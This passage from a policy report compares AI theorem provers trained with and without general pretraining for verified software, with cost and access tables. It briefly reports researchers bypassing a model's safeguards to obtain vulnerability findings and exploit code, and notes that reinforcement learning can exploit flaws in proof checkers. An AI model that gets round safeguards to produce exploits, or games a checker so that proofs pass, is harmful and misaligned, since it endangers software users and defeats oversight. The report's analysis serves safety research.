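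NanoProof is too weak for olympiad or Putnam problems. But it used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, so its scores are a poor guide to what a large prover of this kind could do. Its training is also relevant to whether developers could remove meaningful names from their data. Kripner and Straka randomly renamed the hypotheses in some of its training proofs to vary the examples. They did not measure the effect of the renaming separately, but it didn't prevent the prover from learning.

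### General text

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, shows what pretraining on general text can add to a prover. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a general model, reason through each problem in ordinary language while outlining a proof. A smaller prover filled the gaps in the outline, and the researchers combined the finished proof with DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning. A few hundred such examples were enough to start training a model that could both reason informally and write formal proofs. During reinforcement learning, the model's proofs often departed from its outlines, so the researchers penalised it in the early steps of training for leaving out planned lemmas. This made its proofs more accurate, especially for complex theorems.

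The resulting prover solved 82.4 per cent of the MiniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9 per cent with 8,192. On the Putnam problems, it did much worse than AlphaProof:

| Prover | Text used in pretraining | MiniF2F test | Putnam test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Mathematics and code | 50.8% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | General | 88.9% | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 chip-minutes per problem | Mathematics and code | 96.3% | 27.9% |
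| AlphaProof, 500 chip-days per problem | Mathematics and code | 99.6% | 56.1% |

In 2025, AlphaProof, whose network had no general pretraining, was well ahead of a prover built on a general model with 671 billion parameters. The comparison shows that a prover could be the best in the world without being trained on the general web. General text wasn't necessarily a handicap, since AlphaProof also had extensive reinforcement learning and a sophisticated search, and Hubert and colleagues used a corrected version of MiniF2F.

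Provers built on language models soon caught up on MiniF2F, the easier test. Seed-Prover reached 99.6 per cent, according to Kripner and Straka. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a successor trained on several kinds of task, including proving a statement from a sketch in ordinary language and trying again with a summary of its failures. A prover that can't read English couldn't do either of these tasks in this form.

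More recent work has focused on what to add after general pretraining. *OProver* (2026) describes further training on Lean proofs mixed with code, mathematical reasoning and long documents. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a general model, on 33 billion tokens of proof-related material, including records of agents working with Lean. The resulting model did better on three benchmarks than the same model without this stage, and better than OProver's model of the same size, which was further trained on 65 billion tokens. The choice of formal material therefore matters at least as much as the amount. But we can't tell from this experiment what general pretraining contributes, because every model in it had general pretraining.

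General models also help specialised provers by planning. According to Kripner and Straka, BFS-Prover-V2, a fine-tuned Qwen model, solved 86.1 per cent of MiniF2F alone and 95.1 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned its proofs. This is encouraging for pairing a general model with a restricted prover. The gaps in DeepSeek-V3's outlines were formal statements, which a restricted prover could also work on. But the prover that filled them had started from a pretrained model, so nobody has yet shown that this division of labour works with a restricted one.

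By late 2026, general models had moved far beyond competition problems. A Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, a year after AlphaProof's silver. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can do it.

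On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes the proofs, all three of which have versions in Lean. It also covers a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The three computer scientists who published it credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 Astra.

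These results set a much higher standard for any alternative. Hubert and colleagues described research mathematics as a considerable next step for AlphaProof, partly because it requires new concepts as well as proofs. Minimo and NanoProof are much further from this. A general model is the best choice for a team that needs the strongest prover available today.

### What a fair comparison would need

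The record of general models doesn't show how much of their strength comes from general text. The companies that train on the most text also have the most computing power, the most reinforcement learning and the largest research teams. To separate these, someone would have to train otherwise identical provers on different material:

- general web text, including mathematics and code
- mathematics and code, with the usual comments and explanations
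- the same mathematics and code with ordinary language and meaningful names removed
- formal statements and proofs only.

The provers being compared should differ only in pretraining. Their networks should have the same size and design, practise on the same problems and get the same amount of reinforcement learning. The provers should also use the same version of Lean and the same automated tools. Each should have the same search budget in the final test, since AlphaProof's score on the Putnam problems doubled with more computing power per problem. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several network sizes, because GPT-f's results suggest that the benefit of pretraining may depend on size.

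Computing power is the hardest factor to equalise. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the base models behind some rival provers took about a thousand times as much computation as NanoProof's entire training. If a comparison counts that computation, the restricted prover should get an equal amount. The results would then show which kind of text is better for learning to prove. A team choosing a prover might reasonably ignore the computation used for pretraining, since anyone can download a pretrained model for free. The restricted prover could do well when given equal computation but badly in the comparison that matters to such a team.

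The test problems also matter. MiniF2F is nearly solved, and web training data may include solutions to its problems. Outsiders can't check for them when a developer keeps that data secret. New problems would avoid this risk. For guaranteed safe AI, they should include theorems about large programs, such as those in Vero, the benchmark of whole code repositories, because a prover might be excellent at number theory but poor at the long, repetitive case analysis that software often requires. Some tests should also allow a general model to supply formal lemmas, since a project would probably use a restricted prover that way.

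The researchers should also check every accepted proof independently. While building NanoProof, Kripner and Straka found that their interface to Lean had accepted invalid proofs.

No one has published a comparison of provers with and without general pretraining at the scale of a modern prover. GPT-f's comparison is the closest in design, but its networks were tiny by current standards and none was trained only on mathematics and code. AlphaGeometry2's comparison used a larger network but covered only geometry, where a hand-built engine did much of the proving. Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether small models with classical search can compete with large language models given equal computing power.

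Nobody has therefore shown whether a strong prover can work without information about the world. The evidence that it can is weakest for training on axioms alone, where the best agents still prove only textbook exercises in logic. The evidence is much better for training on mathematics and code, because AlphaProof was ahead of its rivals when it appeared. There is no large test of the option between these two, a prover trained on mathematics and code with the ordinary language removed, which would matter most for safety.

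The lack of such a test is only weak evidence that it would fail. A company that already has a general model has little reason to train a prover without it, even if the restricted prover would be nearly as good. Academic groups have more reason to try but much less computing power. They could start by adding the version that GPT-f's experiment lacked, using NanoProof's published software and networks of several sizes. If the gap between provers with general and mathematical pretraining shrank as they practised on more formal problems, that would be a good reason for a larger attempt.

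## Cost, access and competitiveness

A project that gave up pretrained models would have to train its own prover or go back to writing most proofs by hand. Renting a frontier model is far cheaper, but continued access then depends on the AI company and its government.

### The cost of training a prover

The £18m (about $23m at $1.30 to the pound) that ARIA once set aside for machine learning could not have paid for a new frontier model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, far more than even Safeguarded AI's whole budget of £59m ($77m). Fine-tuning looked affordable because a frontier developer would already have paid for the pretraining.

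A prover trained only on mathematics and code could be much smaller, but its cost depends on how strong it has to be. NanoProof, the small prover that two researchers trained from scratch, used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. At the same price per operation, £18m would cover a training run like AlphaProof's only if NanoProof's training run cost less than £1,800. The project would also have to pay for salaries, failed experiments and formal problems. AlphaProof got most of its problems from a Gemini-based translator, which a project without pretrained models couldn't use.

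A specialised prover can be cheap to run on easy problems and expensive on hard ones. Suppose one of Google's AI chips costs $2 an hour to rent. AlphaProof solved 96 per cent of the MiniF2F test problems using two chip-minutes per problem, which would cost about 7 cents. To get its best score on the Putnam problems, it used 500 chip-days per problem, which would cost $24,000.

### What ARIA's teams can spend

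In her cybersecurity call, Ammann estimates that teams will budget an average of up to £200,000 for computing per eight-week sprint. A project that runs from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 lasts 65 weeks, enough for at most eight sprints. A ten-month project has room for five.

| Project length | Sprints | Computing, at most | Share of a £2.5m award | Share of a £3.5m award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
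| 10 months | 5 | £1.0m | 40% | 29% |
| 15 months | 8 | £1.6m | 64% | 46% |

Computing could take up well over half of a small award. A team of four with £2.5m would have £0.9m left over 15 months for everything else, or £180,000 per person per year. The computing estimate includes all computing, such as running the proof checker, so not all of that money would go to AI companies.

ARIA has funded eight projects at an average of £2.75m each. If each ran for eight sprints and spent its full computing allowance, together they would spend £12.8m, about 70 per cent of the cancelled award. ARIA may therefore spend about as much on AI as it first planned, but mostly on renting it.

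Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives an idea of what a sprint's budget can buy. Over 11 days, dozens of Claude agents turned a known proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, writing about six billion tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's most capable generally available model for technical work costs $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the run's output would cost about $240,000 (£185,000). Anthropic used an internal model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, and at Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million, the output would cost about $300,000.

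These sums leave out the cost of the text the agents read. Rereading stored text costs only $0.20 per million tokens with Fable 5.2, but agents do a lot of it. If they had reread 100 tokens for every token they wrote, the rereading would have added $120,000.

A cybersecurity team would probably get less for its money, because the Claude agents had a published proof to follow and Lean's mathematical library already contained the statement of the theorem. Even with this help, the agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped coordinating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which so that agents can decide what to prove next.

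Smaller jobs can cost very little. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions over three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes). A project that trained its own prover to save money would have to compete with costs this low.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

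Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

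When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same demonstration. A verification project can therefore lose access to a model because of what someone outside the project did with it, even if other models on the market can do the same.

Such an order is a particular problem for a British programme. ARIA normally requires teams to do most of their work in the UK, so most teams would probably have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. After the shutdown, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to some US organisations, while it was still negotiating access for international partners.

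The shutdown didn't interrupt the work of ARIA's teams, because Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the first deadline for proposals, and no team was due to start before September. If the shutdown had fallen within a sprint, it could have taken up 19 of the 42 days for building and proving. A team could have continued with an older Claude model, which the order didn't cover.

Switching to another American company might not have given it access to the newest models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. By autumn, several groups outside OpenAI were using GPT-5.6 models to write proofs and look for flaws in Lean.

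There appears to be no public report of a verification project losing work because of the shutdown or a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few projects could have come to depend on it. The next interruption could do more damage if teams have built a year's work around one model.

### Safeguards that interrupt security work

Verifying software can look a lot like attacking it. A blue team that can't prove its SSH server is secure might ask the model for a way to break into it, just as an attacker would.

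Anthropic blocks dangerous requests with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect them. It deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The classifier it added to get the model back online flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

The safeguards have since become less disruptive. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that users of its coding agent would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions with Fable 5.1. That model is allowed to identify vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic's Opus models still handle searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs and penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission.

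These limits matter most to ARIA's red team, whose job is to break into software. Blue teams may run into them too as they extend their proofs to compiled programs. Security teams can apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards, but the project then also depends on its supplier's approval.

If a classifier sends a proof task to a weaker model, the guarantee is unaffected, but the team loses time and the weaker model may fail to find a proof.

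Privacy can also restrict which models a team uses. By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to Fable models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some customers can arrange exceptions, but a team working on unpublished software for a power company would have to either arrange one or accept the retention before sending any code.

### Changing models during a project

Even without a government order, the model a project uses won't stay the same for long. Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5 within six months, and companies retire old versions as new ones appear. A 15-month project will probably span several generations of models. A new model is usually stronger, but instructions and tools tuned to one version may work less well with the next.

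Teams can make it easier to switch models by keeping the checks separate from the model. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that works with Claude Code, Codex or any other coding agent that offers the right connections. Whichever agent is used, the proof assistant Coq checks each proof, and the surrounding software stops commands that run too long and rejects placeholders for missing proofs.

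Proofs alone may not catch a replacement model's mistakes. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents writing security software in SPARK. Each program must pass automatic proof checks, tests with known answers, and tests of whether it can communicate with established programs such as OpenSSH. If a new model misread a part of the SSH standard that the specification didn't cover, testing the program with OpenSSH might reveal the mistake.

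### Finished proofs and changed programs

A project that lost access to all language models would keep its finished proofs. Anyone with Lean and enough computing power can recheck the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without Claude, because Anthropic has published it. Anthropic rechecked the 29,511 theorems that the final result uses. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so users of their software can also recheck the proofs without a model.

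The protection lasts only as long as the software stays the same. Suppose the makers of the infusion pump decide to simplify the function that limits each dose, using Lean's built-in function for the smaller of two numbers:

```lean
def cap (limit x : Nat) : Nat := min limit x

theorem cap_le (limit x : Nat) : cap limit x ≤ limit :=
  Nat.min_le_left limit x
```

The function returns the same doses as before and the theorem's wording is unchanged, but the old proof no longer works because it used the command "split", and the new definition has no visible cases to split. Here the repair takes one line, which a programmer could find in Lean's library.

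Microsoft is using Lean and AI agents to verify new code in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning the published standard into a formal specification and the Rust code into a mathematical model, then proving that the two agree. If engineers rewrite the code to make it faster, as they often do, the specification can stay the same, but they need a new model of the code and at least some new proofs.

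Proofs about compiled code go out of date even more easily, since a new version of the compiler can change the machine code even when the program stays the same. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average almost 1.5 million lines per library. Without a model, the maintainers of a typical library would have little hope of repairing a proof of that size after a major change.

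According to Dalal, even experts often take ten times as long to formalise a proof by hand as to write it on paper. A project that has used AI to prove far more than its staff could prove by hand will therefore need AI for as long as it maintains the software. It can reduce this dependence by asking for short, well-organised proofs and dividing programs into parts, so that a change to one part leaves most of the proofs intact.

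### Open-weight models as a fallback

A team that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer or a government does later. The team can run the model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send confidential code to anyone, and no outside classifier will interrupt its work.

Open-weight models can handle many short tasks, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did far worse than GPT-5.6-Terra on Vero's whole code repositories. A team that had to fall back on an open-weight model could probably repair many proofs after small changes, but its more ambitious work might stop.

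Open-weight models can also do some of the security work that safeguards block. Kimi K2.7, a successor to the open-weight Kimi K2.5, was one of the models that reproduced the results Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Attackers can use such models just as easily, which is a reason not to delay work on verification.

To keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback, a team could test it every sprint on a sample of the team's own proof repairs and have enough hardware, or a contract for it, to run the model at short notice. This would reduce the project's dependence on suppliers, but the project would still depend on general pretraining, because open-weight models also go through it.

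### Training on ARIA's tools

Dalrymple expects AI companies to come to depend on Safeguarded AI too. He told ARIA in an interview that they were eager for hard new tasks to train their next models on. The programme's open-source tools could supply these tasks, for example verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol. A model can sometimes pass tests with code that works only on those tests, but a proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple called this "a win-win", because models trained on the tools would make the tools more useful.

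Both sides would benefit, but ARIA depends on AI companies more than they depend on it. The companies can already train on Lean and pay people to write harder tasks. ARIA cancelled its fine-tuning project, so it needs someone else to make models proficient in the programme's new modelling language.

Reinforcement learning is very good at finding flaws, so ARIA should have the programme's proof checker attacked and repaired before companies train models on it.

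The arrangement could help keep the tools maintained after the programme ends, which Ammann lists among her unsolved questions, because companies that train on them would have a reason to contribute. Open-source tools would also be available to anyone who wanted to train a knowledge-restricted prover. The programme's specifications and proofs, with the names and comments removed, could provide some of the formal problems such a prover needs.

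### When a restricted prover could compete

A law could create demand for restricted provers whatever they cost. For example, a government might require them for proofs about the software that confines AI agents. But the government would have to explain why a checked proof from a general model wasn't good enough. If the concern was what the model might do while searching for a proof, a rule requiring provers to be isolated would address it more directly, and general models could meet that rule too. Requiring restricted provers would also leave some software unverified if they were too weak to verify it.

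Existing rules might slightly favour restricted provers, because California's definition of a frontier model would seem to exclude them. These provers might also attract less attention from export-control officials, unless they became good at finding ways to attack software.

In narrow areas, provers with no knowledge of the world already compete very well. The agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* write the code and annotations, but two hand-built solvers, CVC5 and Z3, do the proving. A trained prover could attempt similar routine claims that are too hard for these solvers, such as that a complicated loop never reads past the end of a list. Verification tools generate such claims automatically from ordinary code, so developers could collect millions without a language model to translate them. In AlphaGeometry2's experiment, plentiful examples made pretraining unnecessary.

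A restricted prover could also save money in a mixed design, where a general model plans the proof and the restricted prover fills in the gaps. For example, a team might otherwise spend £1.2m of its £1.6m computing budget on proof search. If a small prover did half of that work at a tenth of the cost, the team would save £540,000. Eight such teams would save £4.3m, which might be enough to pay for a modest prover.

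However, a small prover fine-tuned from an open-weight general model could save as much, and several already exist. The savings are therefore a good reason to use a small prover, but not to train one from scratch. To justify that training, a team would need to value the prover's lack of world knowledge for its own sake.

Cheaper training would help restricted provers most on work that doesn't keep getting harder. A prover that maintains proofs about a finished library only has to be good enough for that job, even if a frontier model is better. The frontier model's advantage matters a great deal in ARIA's sprints, where the targets keep rising. Falling prices also make general models cheaper, so restricted provers wouldn't necessarily become more competitive with them.

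A project that needs verified software soon has a very strong case for using general models. It pays at most a few hundred thousand pounds a sprint to use systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and it keeps every proof they complete. ARIA might do more good by spending money on verifying proof checkers or auditing specifications than on a restricted prover.

A public body might still want a restricted prover for work it would hesitate to give a general model, such as searching unsupervised for months through exact descriptions of the software that confines AI agents. It could own the prover, so no company or foreign government could withdraw it. An open-weight model offers the same independence, but it comes with extensive knowledge of people, networks and past attacks. Whether avoiding that knowledge is worthwhile depends on how much proving ability the prover would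 lose without it.
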